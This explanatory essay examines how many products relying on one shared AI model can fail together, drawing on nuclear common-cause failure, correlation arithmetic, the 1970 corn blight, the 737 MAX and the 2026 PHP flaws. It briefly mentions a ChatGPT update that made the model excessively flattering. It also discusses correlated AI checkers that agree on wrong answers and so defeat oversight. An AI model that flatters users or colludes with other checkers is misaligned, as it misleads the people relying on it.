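# Correlated failure across many deployments of one AI model

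## What a shared model is and what makes failures correlated

Correlated failure across AI deployments is the tendency of separate products and institutions to fail together because they rely on the same AI model. If a bank's fraud screen, a hospital's note-taking software and a school's tutoring program all send their text to one model, a defect in that model can show up in all three, even though they look unrelated to their users. Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem, now called common-cause failure, since the 1970s, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

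### The model and the layers on top of it

The shared part is usually a *foundation model*, a large AI model that a developer trains once on very broad data and that many organizations then adapt to many jobs. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which coined the term, compares a flaw in such a model to a manufacturing fault in a part used in many cars or airplanes.

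To train a general-purpose AI model, the developer collects text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and runs it through a network of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each time the model predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. The model gains its general competence over weeks or months of this process. A later stage, post-training, shapes how it behaves, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Models are shared because of this cost. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that such an expensive model pays for itself only if people use it repeatedly. According to Bengio and colleagues, by early 2026 a small number of models, mostly American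 and Chinese, were the basis for applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields that together affected billions of users.

The *provider* is the company that trains or serves the model and can change it for its users. A *deployment* is one use of the model by one organization for one purpose. If an insurer builds a claims assistant that calls another company's model over the internet, the assistant is a deployment and the other company is the provider.

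Hardly anyone deploys a model on its own. The insurer writes standing instructions that tell the model its job, its tone and what to refuse. The model receives these before every customer's message. The insurer may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the insurer's own material, as a hospital might with a large collection of radiology images. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the insurer would then be running a descendant of the shared model. It probably connects a store of documents, so that software can look up the relevant policy and add it to the model's input before the model answers. It may also give the model tools for tasks such as searching a database or issuing a payment. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call a language model with this kind of software around it an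 *agent*. Finally, the insurer adds checks, both filters that block certain inputs or outputs and people who review what the system proposes.

These layers can keep a flaw in the model from becoming a failure in the product. A filter can catch a bad output, and a retrieved document can supply a fact that the model lacks. But some layers offer less protection than they appear to. Human reviewers tend to accept what a machine proposes, a habit called automation bias, and Bengio and colleagues add that people can only decide so fast. The insurer's layers also don't change the provider's serving software, which every customer shares.

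Failures can also be correlated without a shared model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes single-model risk, where one model underpins hundreds of applications, from multi-model risk, where different models fail together, for example because their developers trained them on similar data.

### Outage and wrong behavior

A shared model can stop, so that requests time out and every product that depends on it goes down, or it can keep running and give wrong answers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates these as halt failures and content failures, and also classifies failures by whether anything alerts the user. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, makes nearly the same distinction for design defects shared by several parts of a reactor's control system.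 Such a defect can disable a safety function or trigger an action when none was needed.

Outages tend to get noticed. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a catalog of faults in software that routes requests to several model providers, describes one from its own testing. The provider returned an error to 100 automated agents. All 100 retried at the same fixed interval and hit the provider's usage limit together each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently even though the original error was momentary. This is a very simple correlated failure, and it produced error codes that ordinary monitoring picks up.

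Another fault in the same tests occurred when two processes handled one conversation at the same time. One process overwrote what the other had saved, so the model received a history with missing turns and gave worse answers. Every request still returned a success code, and Pandey and Singh found the problem only because they happened to be measuring how consistent the model stayed over long conversations.

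Their evidence is limited because they work for a company in this market, the catalog has only five entries, and in the lost-conversation case the model itself worked properly. They left the category for model behavior empty because they found no case that met their standard of proof. The catalog is good evidence that ordinary monitoring misses wrong content, but it doesn't show how often a provider's model goes wrong unnoticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring this. It reports a study of seven ways AI agents fail in production, in which no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of the outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

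Part of the difficulty is that a language model's wrong answers read as well as its right ones. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which draws on eight weeks of incidents in one continuously running agent system, has the term "fail-plausible" for this. Partial faults in older cloud systems left the monitoring software without a signal, while a faulty language model supplies its human reader with a false one. (Older reliability engineering complicates the vocabulary here. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that produces no output at all, while Pandey and Singh use "silent" for one that returns wrong output without an alarm.)

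Sharing a model makes failures even harder to detect. An operator who doubts an answer might check it against another system's, but agreement means little if both systems run on the same model. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, miss the same new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree. Each operator also sees only its own errors, so related failures at forty companies look like ordinary mistakes until someone compares them. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers find it hard to keep track of all the applications one model supports, so even the provider may struggle to make that comparison.

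### The flaw and its trigger

A defect that every deployment inherits makes them fail together only when something triggers it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, bases its account of common-cause failure in nuclear control systems on this point. A fault enters several systems, usually through a design error, and stays latent because testing never reached the conditions that expose it. Then an event supplies those conditions, and the fault makes all of the systems fail. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, similarly defines common-cause failure as the concurrent failure that results when a single event triggers a single systematic fault.

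The trigger determines whether the failures coincide. According to one of the standards that Oak Ridge surveys, components with the same latent fault may fail at random or all at once, depending on the fault and what triggers it. Suppose a model misreads dates in some rare format. If customers send such dates occasionally, deployments fail on different days, and the provider may hear of the problem and fix it after the first few failures. If a government form that everybody processes switches to that format on January 1, the same flaw makes every deployment fail that day.

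Speed of repair matters for the same reason. In the nuclear definitions, failures count as concurrent when the interval between them is too short for repair. A provider that finds and fixes a fault within hours can therefore turn what would have been a common failure into a few separate ones.

For foundation models, three kinds of trigger matter most:

- The provider changes something: a new version, a revised instruction, a setting in the serving software. This case is slightly odd, because the change often brings in the flaw and sets it off at the same moment, with no latent period at all.
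- An event in the world, such as a pandemic or a market crash, makes the model's training data a poor guide to the cases that every deployment now meets.
- An attacker finds an input that defeats the model and uses it against many deployments. The fraudsters in Reid and colleagues' example belong here.

None of these requires the model to intend anything.

### How strongly failures go together

The pairwise correlation, *r*, measures how strongly two deployments tend to fail together. Each deployment's record has a 1 for every month in which it failed and a 0 for every month in which it did not. The correlation is the covariance of the two records divided by the square root of the product of their variances. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies this definition to the errors of AI systems that check the same piece of work. For records of ones and zeros, the covariance is the chance that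 both deployments fail in the same month minus the chance that both would fail if they were independent. So *r* is 0 when one deployment's failure gives no information about the other's, and 1 when the two always fail together.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a test in which two agents on the same model failed 39.4 percent and 37.2 percent of a set of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent of missions. They both failed on the same 36.3 percent, a correlation (*r*) of about 0.92. Mistakes passed from one agent to the other cannot explain such results, because the correlation also appeared in set-ups where neither agent saw the other's output.

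If 1,000 deployments each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, an average of 10 fail per month, whatever the correlation. If the failures are independent, the monthly number stays close to 10, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 3, and a month with no failures would come about once in 1,900 years. If the failures are fully shared, all 1,000 deployments fail together in an average of 1 month in 100, and none fail in the other months.

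Between these extremes, with *N* deployments that each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the number of failures is

*N p*(1 − *p*) [1 + (*N* − 1) *r*]

The formula adds up, over all *N* deployments, each one's own variance, *p*(1 − *p*), and its covariance of *r p*(1 − *p*) with each of the *N* − 1 others. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the derivation for the equivalent case of an average. At a correlation of 0.1, the total variance is 9.9 × 100.9, or about 999, which gives a standard deviation of about 32.

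| Correlation | Average failures per month | Standard deviation | Other deployments expected to fail in a month when a given one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 109 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 999 |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds slight. Among 1,000 deployments it makes the spread ten times as wide as independence would.

Two sets of 1,000 deployments can have the same correlation, *r*, of about 0.1 and very different worst months. In the first set, a bad condition reaches every deployment about once in eleven months, roughly 109 of them fail, and none fail in between. In the second, about nine deployments fail every month for unrelated reasons, and once in 1,000 months (83 years) all 1,000 fail together. Someone who watched the second set for five years would have a 94 percent chance of seeing only independent failures, and would then estimate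 the correlation at close to zero.

The same arithmetic limits an obvious remedy, which is to consult several sources and average them. If each of *N* sources makes an error with variance *s*², and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the average error is

(1 − *r*) *s*²/*N* + *r s*²

which is a rearrangement of a result in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). The part with *N* under it shrinks as sources are added. The part *r s*² stays where it is. To see why, think of each source's error as a piece of its own plus a piece that all the sources have in common. Averaging cancels the individual pieces, since some are too high and some too low. The common piece is the same number in every source, and the average of a thousand copies of a number is that number.

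So at a correlation of 0.1, no number of sources does better than ten independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies this to AI agents that vote on an answer. If their errors stay positively correlated, adding agents does not guarantee a more reliable majority. The limit can be low even when the models come from different developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families gave about as much information as two independent ones.

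People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what it means for a society that relies on a few models. Some think that sharing a model replaces frequent small, local failures, which societies usually learn from, with rare failures that happen everywhere at once. Others think a shared model is easier to correct, because one repair reaches every deployment.

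## The view that a shared model removes the small failures society learns from

The idea that societies learn safety from small failures owes much to Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. From the late 1970s he argued against requiring proof that a new technology was safe before anyone could use it. He thought this requirement was self-defeating because people mostly learn what is dangerous by trying things and getting some of them wrong.

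Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the journal *American Scientist*, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which many saw as refuting his argument. "Without error there is no learning," he replied. He argued that the first versions of anything are unreliable and the pioneers suffer for it, but experience then removes the bugs and the second generation gets something safer. If fewer people try, they make fewer mistakes to learn from, and more of the original errors remain.

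In the same letter he separates two ways of coping with risk: anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harms, and resilience, the ability to respond and recover after something unexpected. He wanted a balance of the two and thought his contemporaries relied far too much on anticipation. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) describes trial and error as a way of courting small dangers to avoid or soften large ones. Walter Olson's review of the book in Reason, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, quotes its warning that if the parts of a system never face risks, the whole "will become unable to adapt to new dangers." Some of the support for his argument came from ecology, according to *Carrying the Fire*, Hidden Cove's essay on the book. The ecologist C. S. Holling had found that populations in mild, stable environments stay more constant from year to year but cope worse with a rare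 extreme.

Resilience in this sense depends on variety. Wildavsky defended nuclear power, but he said he would want to limit it if it ever looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can fall back on the others. "I would prefer to diversify rather than unify risks," he wrote. He expected unified risk to make serious harm less likely in general, but more likely to be catastrophic if the unexpected did happen. His reasons concerned large organizations, which he thought would respond uniformly and late, but 1,000 deployments that share every failure follow the same pattern. His theory therefore supports letting people try a new technology, as long as they don't all try the same one.

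### From many failures to one

Trial and error works only if each error is small enough to survive and the errors come at different times. When one hospital's scheduling software breaks, other hospitals can take its patients. Their managers also have time to check for the same fault because their own software is still running.

Separate systems fail at different times partly because different people built them at different dates and made different mistakes. If all the hospitals move to one AI model, they will share any fault in the model itself. A situation that makes the model fail at one hospital can make it fail at all of them, possibly on the same day. Nobody then has the chance to learn from an earlier failure elsewhere, so the first failure anyone sees may also be the largest.

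If the same 1,000 deployments, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, fail independently, about 600 separate failures will occur over five years. That is about one every three days, and after each one nearly all the other deployments will still be working. If they share every failure, all 1,000 will fail together, and the average wait for the first failure is a little over eight years. The chance of no failure in five years is then 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 percent, so an observer would more likely than not report a perfect safety record for that period.

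Real cases lie between these two. In a simple intermediate case, the deployments form equal groups, say one for each model. Members of a group always fail together, while the groups fail independently.

| Number of groups | Deployments in each group | Average number of group failures in five years | Chance of no failure in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 600 | practically zero |
| 10 | 100 | 6 | 0.2 percent |
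| 4 | 250 | 2.4 | 9 percent |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 55 percent |

Every row has the same average total of 600 deployment failures over the five years, but the rows differ in how many separate occasions there are to learn from. Ten independent models would almost guarantee at least one warning that left most deployments unaffected. However, models from different developers may not be close to independent.

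Small failures can also continue under a shared model. In the earlier example, about nine deployments fail every month for reasons of their own, and all 1,000 fail together once in 83 years. Five years would then yield about 540 small failures and, most probably, no large one. Operators would learn a good deal from the small failures about badly written instructions, missing documents and careless reviewers, but nothing about the flaw in the model. As they fixed the local problems, their record would improve, and they might reasonably conclude that they no longer needed the older software or the extra staff. This case is harder for people who worry about shared models, because the small failures continue and the system appears to be learning.

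### Who holds this view of AI

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety, has a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It warns that finance, healthcare and other critical sectors could suffer systemic failures if something goes wrong with one widely used model. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, still lists reliance on a small number of models as a source of single points of failure, but it gives the subject less room, and its chapters on systemic risk deal with labor markets and human autonomy. The 2021 Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model" raised the same concern earlier, with its comparison to a faulty car part.

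The Gradient Institute, the Australian research organization where Reid and O'Callaghan work, has looked at a smaller version of the problem, in which AI agents on one model check each other, like the five fraud detectors in Reid and colleagues' example. The institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls the danger "monoculture collapse." Wildavsky assumed that people would at least recognize an error when they saw one, but if the failing agents all agree, even the large failure might pass for a success. The institute concedes that the problem was mostly a theoretical worry when it first described it in mid-2025. The evidence it has cited since then is about models making the same mistakes on test questions, and does not show institutions failing together.

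prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the worry to the level of states. In prue's scenario, several governments rely on AI systems with similar designs and overlapping training data. All the systems misread some minor military drills as preparation for war, and officials who are used to good advice don't question it when every system is equally alarmed. prue calls the scenario "somewhat absurd and imperfect," and it is an illustration more than a forecast.

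These writers give a plausible account of how one flaw could reach many users, but evidence that small failures are becoming rarer is harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 states that there is little research on predicting or preventing single points of failure in AI. Much of the argument therefore rests on precedents from other fields, two of which come up often.

### The corn blight of 1970

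Most American corn is hybrid, grown from seed that companies produce by crossing one line of corn with another. To stop the seed plants from pollinating themselves, workers used to pull off the tassels, the male flowers, by hand. From the early 1960s the companies saved that labor by breeding in a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which leaves a plant without working pollen. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90 percent of the corn that American farmers grew in 1970 had this trait.

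Unknown to the breeders, the gene responsible also made the plants highly susceptible to race T, a new strain of a fungus that had until then been a minor nuisance in the United States. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* distinguishes uniformity from vulnerability in a way that carries over well to AI. Uniformity alone doesn't make a crop vulnerable, and crops that differ in most respects can still be vulnerable together if they share one susceptible trait. Farmers in 1970 were growing many varieties of corn with different names and appearances, but the fungus could attack nearly all of them through the same gene.

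National corn production was about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 percent, below a forecast of 4.8 billion, although Bauer attributes part of the loss to drought. Some farmers lost nearly everything, and Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the total cost at $1 billion in the money of the time.

There had been warnings for more than a decade, as Jack Doyle recounts in *Altered Harvest* (1985; the horticultural site Webgrower reprints the first chapter). Two plant breeders in the Philippines saw the fungus ruin corn with the Texas trait as early as 1957 and published reports in 1962 and 1965. A scientist at Pioneer, the largest seed company, suggested that the Philippine climate might be to blame for the damage there. In 1963 the Illinois plant pathologist A. L. Hooker tested the same lines of corn against the fungus, but he didn't use race T, so he found no difference between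 corn with the trait and corn without it. He left the result unpublished. In 1968 ears rotted on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa, and scientists attributed the rot to a combination of two familiar diseases. It came back in scattered fields in 1969. Hooker isolated race T that September but didn't publish his paper on it until August 1970. The fungus had turned up in southern Florida that February, and by August the wind had carried it to the Midwest, where farmers had planted months before. On August 1 the Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record crop.

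The recovery depended on things that had stayed outside the monoculture. Stored grain covered the shortfall. Seed companies still had corn with normal cytoplasm, and they raised extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. But according to Doyle, they had enough resistant seed for only about 23 percent of the 1971 crop. Bauer gives the weather most of the credit for saving that year's crop, because a warm, dry spring let farmers plant early and a cool, dry spell from mid-July held the fungus back. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone.

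*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the textbook account of the epidemic as a catastrophic mistake by an industry that ignored the dangers of uniformity. It argues that the epidemic was an unlucky consequence of a sensible innovation, and that public researchers ended it quickly. Both accounts could be right. Nobody could have known about race T when the trait came into use. But the Philippine reports did exist, and breeders would probably have paid them more attention if they had had other traits to choose from and less money at stake in this one.

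### The dispute over Microsoft's dominance

On September 24, 2003, seven computer security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* through an industry association (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that so many computers ran Microsoft's software that its dominance had become a security risk. Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, quoted them the same day as saying that "the goal must be to break the monoculture." EDRi, a European digital rights group, reported that they had called for governments to step in, and that the security firm @stake had fired one of them, Daniel Geer, saying that he had not cleared the paper with the company.

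Computers that run the same code have the same flaws, so one working attack works on all of them. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) compares this to the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when a single disease destroyed a crop of genetically identical plants. Geer insisted that the complaint was not "Microsoft bashing" and that the danger grew with a country's dependence on its computers.

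Critics disputed the diagnosis. Schneier recalls that the security expert Marcus Ranum wrote an essay dismissing the paper. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg said that any popular operating system attracts attackers and that the real weakness was the connections between machines. He noted that Apple's computers had plenty of viruses in the early 1990s, when the company's market share was in double digits. But if attackers go where the users are, then concentration does increase the danger, whoever makes the product. The National Academies describe the same thing in farming, where a pest that faces a single variety has only one set of defenses to overcome. On this account, a monoculture exposes everyone to the same trigger and also makes that trigger more worth finding. Gartenberg's point about connections is stronger, since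 different kinds of machines can still pass problems to one another.

There were plenty of warnings in this case. The Blaster worm had spread through Windows computers the month before the paper came out, using a flaw they shared. The flaw was already public, and the worm spread because many owners hadn't installed the fix Microsoft had released in July.

Governments didn't break up the monoculture, and the remedy came mostly from Microsoft. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that the company decided to scramble the code in Windows Vista, its next system, so that an attack that worked on one machine wouldn't automatically work on another. Geer claimed "total vindication," with some justification, because Microsoft was adding diversity where attackers had exploited sameness. His critics could reply that everyone was still using Windows. In 2010, the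 security research firm Securosis thought that much of the original argument had assumed a careless Microsoft, which had since improved its products dramatically.

### Whether the flaw stays hidden

Both precedents count against the claim that the first visible failure is the large one. Nearly the whole American corn crop had the Texas trait, yet it failed first in a few seed fields, then on scattered farms across three states, and everywhere only in the third year. A bad car part, the Stanford report's comparison, also usually fails in some cars before others, and the manufacturer recalls the rest.

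The argument's weakness is its assumption that a shared flaw causes no failures until it causes them everywhere at once. If 1,000 deployments share a flaw and each has an independent 1 percent chance of triggering it every month, about ten fail in the first month. If the provider needs that month to trace the cause and repair the model, the other 990 never fail from this flaw. If it needs a year, about 114 fail and 886 do not. These small failures are more useful than they would be among unrelated systems, because what anyone learns from one applies to all the other deployments.

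So the argument holds in full only when the trigger reaches most deployments faster than anyone can work out what is wrong. The fungus took about six months to spread from Florida to Minnesota, which was quick for plant breeders, who need a season to grow new seed. A provider's change to its model can reach every customer within hours unless the provider staggers the rollout.

Defenders of the view can make a more modest claim, that small failures help only if somebody recognizes them as the same failure, and that a shared flaw can produce years of warnings that nobody connects. The corn story supports this fairly well. One seed company, Funk Brothers, had noticed by 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable, and it went back to an older kind of seed, but its competitors kept selling the susceptible kind. Institutions that use the same AI model could easily repeat this,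 although their common provider has a better chance of seeing the pattern than anyone had in 1969.

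## The view that a shared model is easier to correct

Some people think a shared model is easier to correct because every customer's requests go to one provider. They grant that every deployment shares any flaw in the model, but they expect people to find that flaw sooner and fix it more completely than they would a thousand separate flaws.

### What sharing makes easier

Suppose a note-taking model used in clinics leaves out a patient's drug allergy in 1 consultation in 100,000. A clinic with 1,000 consultations a month would see this about once every eight years, and the staff would probably put it down to chance. If 500 such clinics use the same model, the omission happens about five times a month, and five similar complaints to one provider look like a pattern. If the clinics used 500 different models, each with its own rare fault, just as many patients might be harmed, but hardly anyone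 would have two cases of the same fault to compare.

The provider also has to repair the model only once. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can replace the faulty version, and most products built on the model will have the repair at their next request. Owners of separate systems have to make separate repairs, and some never do, which is how the Blaster worm could spread weeks after Microsoft had published the fix. A provider can also undo its own mistakes by returning everyone to the earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, days after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't repair or roll back the downloaded copies.

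Testing a shared model also costs less per customer. The chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 fault in *n* independent test cases is 0.99999 to the power of *n*, which falls to 5 percent at about 300,000 cases. If checking each case costs a dollar, a provider with 1,000 customers can run that many for $300 per customer. A hospital group with its own model would have to pay the whole $300,000 and would probably test less.

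Finally, deployments differ in what they do and when they do it. A tax adviser's assistant is busiest in spring and a ski resort's in winter, and some customers send long contracts while others send photographs. The deployment whose work comes closest to the conditions that expose a flaw will tend to fail first, which gives warning while the others still run. If 1,000 deployments each have an independent 1 percent chance a month of setting off the flaw, the first failure comes after about three days on average. There is no such warning if a trigger reaches all of them at the same time.

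### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, is a good test of these arguments. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft has two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Every MAX had this design, and the pilots' manuals didn't describe MCAS.

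On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a false reading from one sensor had set off MCAS. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States, the last major country to act, did so on March 13. The American grounding lasted 20 months, during which Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to act less often and less forcefully.

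This is close to what the optimists predict. Sensors go wrong at different times on different aircraft, so a flaw shared by the whole fleet appeared in one aircraft and then in another, and the correction covered them all. The review also found other problems, including a flight computer fault that test pilots discovered in a simulator.

But 157 people died in a second crash after the first had exposed the flaw. The flaw had also appeared the night before the Lion Air crash, when MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft with a different crew, who saved the flight by switching off the motor that moves the tail surface. Their report to the maintenance staff left out much of what had happened, and the aircraft flew again in the morning. Within ten days of the crash, Boeing and the American regulator, the FAA, reminded MAX operators around the world of the procedure that the earlier crew had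 used. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the motor, but their aircraft was going so fast that they couldn't move the tail surface by hand, and they apparently switched the motor on again. The first correction had reached operators quickly but didn't prevent the second crash.

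The second correction depended on investigators, a regulator that could ground the fleet, and other aircraft. AI has only partial equivalents. The country where an airliner crashes investigates under an international agreement, and flight recorders usually supply the evidence. AI has no investigating bodies as well established as those in aviation. The closest equivalent to a flight recorder is the provider's log of requests and answers, but some business customers choose terms under which the provider keeps no log. A model's errors are also harder to notice than a plane crash, because a wrong answer may look like a right one.

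The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the kind of power over AI models that aviation regulators have over aircraft. It requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and it lets the European Commission order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Whether the Commission would use that power on a widely used model depends on what alternatives its users have. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, fewer than 400 were in service out of more than 20,000 airliners, so airlines cancelled some flights and used other aircraft. A model that thousands of products depend on would be harder to withdraw. Unlike Boeing, AI providers can return to the previous version almost immediately, but this helps only if the latest update introduced the flaw.

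### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A more recent case is PHP, a programming language for websites. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that an estimated 70 percent of websites use it. On October 21 the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), both flaws were in parts of the language that nearly every request uses. In one, a request that ran out of memory at a certain moment could leave half-finished data that PHP later treated as valid.

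Sharing one language helped people find its flaws. On August 11 OpenAI and the security firm Calif had separately reported the same root cause, and the security firm Wiz found a further line of attack that month. A language with few users would hardly have had so many skilled people looking at it at once. But news of the flaws leaked two days before the project planned to publish the fixes. Deniz (2026) recalls in *php2shell* that the advice was to take sites down until the fix arrived. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. Banks in Japan went offline, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

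Attackers first tried to use the exploit on October 17, days before the patches, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Dozens of experts gave Greig (2026) the same account in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, and said that most of the published attack code worked only in laboratory conditions. By October 26 attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A November 4 headline on Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes the exploit as ravaging servers, which doesn't fit the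 other accounts. In a December postmortem, Irei was still asking whether the emergency had been real or the security industry had overreacted.

In *I want my Wednesday back* (2026), the developer Lucas Luitjes offers a good explanation for the lack of damage. The best attack code Luitjes could find required the attacker to send four requests in a row to the same one of a server's many PHP processes, and to know the exact versions of PHP and the operating system. Luitjes assumed 50 common software combinations and about 1,000 possible process counts, which makes 50,000 attempts. At ten seconds each, trying them all would take nearly six days, and the site's owner would probably notice. So a flaw in shared software was hard to exploit everywhere because the installations differed in ways unrelated to security. Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner, attributed more of the lack of damage to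 luck, since these particular flaws happened to be very hard to exploit. Both explanations may be right, but neither gives much assurance about the next flaw.

The case gives less support to the argument about a single repair. There was one fix, but the owner of each server had to install it. Deniz's team upgraded more than 300 sites in 24 hours because it already had an inventory of them and automated tools. The PHP project no longer supports PHP 8.1 and older, and it published only minimal source code fixes for some of those versions. Sanabria adds that PHP also runs inside old routers and storage devices. A hosted AI model avoids these installation problems, but its repair can still be incomplete. On November 19 the project patched seven more critical flaws, and Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell among them. According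 to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026), another flaw had become public two days after the October release, and users waited about a month for its fix.

A developer had seen the first signs of the memory flaw two years earlier, in 2024, while fixing something else. The security team worked out several repairs, but each might have broken existing websites, created a new way to crash servers or forced changes on many outside programmers. The PHP Foundation admits that the team "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice," and that work stalled and restarted over months. Nobody then knew of a practical attack, which made it easier to wait. Because so many people depended on PHP, the flaw needed fixing, but the team also had reason to hesitate over any change.

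PHP's huge user base had not paid for much testing either. The 2024 audit was PHP's first external one in years, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for it with public money. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read each report and try to reproduce it. Between July and mid-October 2026, they published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The large AI providers have far more money, but sharing a model only makes good testing affordable, and someone still has to decide to pay for it.

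### Whether slow adoption leaves time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a broader reason to expect that people will have time to correct errors. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic effects to take decades. New methods may arrive quickly, but developers then have to turn them into products, and organizations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned the layout of their factories around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. Developers of self-driving cars spent more than two decades on them because safety limited how much they could expand each round of testing.

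On this account, most errors appear while AI still has a limited role and people can still do the work without it. For example, a hospital partway through adopting a model still has staff who remember the old procedure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold this view even though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

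Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" much as Wildavsky did. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives the example of the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and got better at patching it, and nobody restricted access to computers. They concede that the transition was painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down leading websites.

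Slow adoption limits how much harm a failure can do, because fewer important tasks depend on the model. It does much less to spread failures out in time. An organization may take five years to adopt a model, but the provider's next update can then reach it within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people who want to cause harm don't have to wait for organizations to adapt, so they rely on resilience rather than slow adoption to deal with misuse. Some kinds of adoption are also fast, since billions of people already use applications built on a few models.

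One of their reasons for expecting slow progress also weakens the case for pooled evidence. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten. Its managers may not want to share sensitive data with an AI company, and in some sectors, such as healthcare, the law may forbid it. Developers may therefore have to learn separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organization. A provider in that position would see far fewer of its model's failures than the clinic example assumes.

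Narayanan and Kapoor's writing on concentration more clearly supports the other side. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit powerful models to a few approved companies, partly because, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, it creates single points of failure. The later essay calls a policy that relies on "a single chokepoint" brittle and prefers defenses spread across society. In slides on the same subject, Narayanan warns that many proposed defenses against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power and so make society less resilient. These arguments concern misuse and government restrictions, not a popular model that gives wrong answers. But if resilience comes from having many separate defenders, it shrinks when they all rely on the same model, whether because of government policy or the market.

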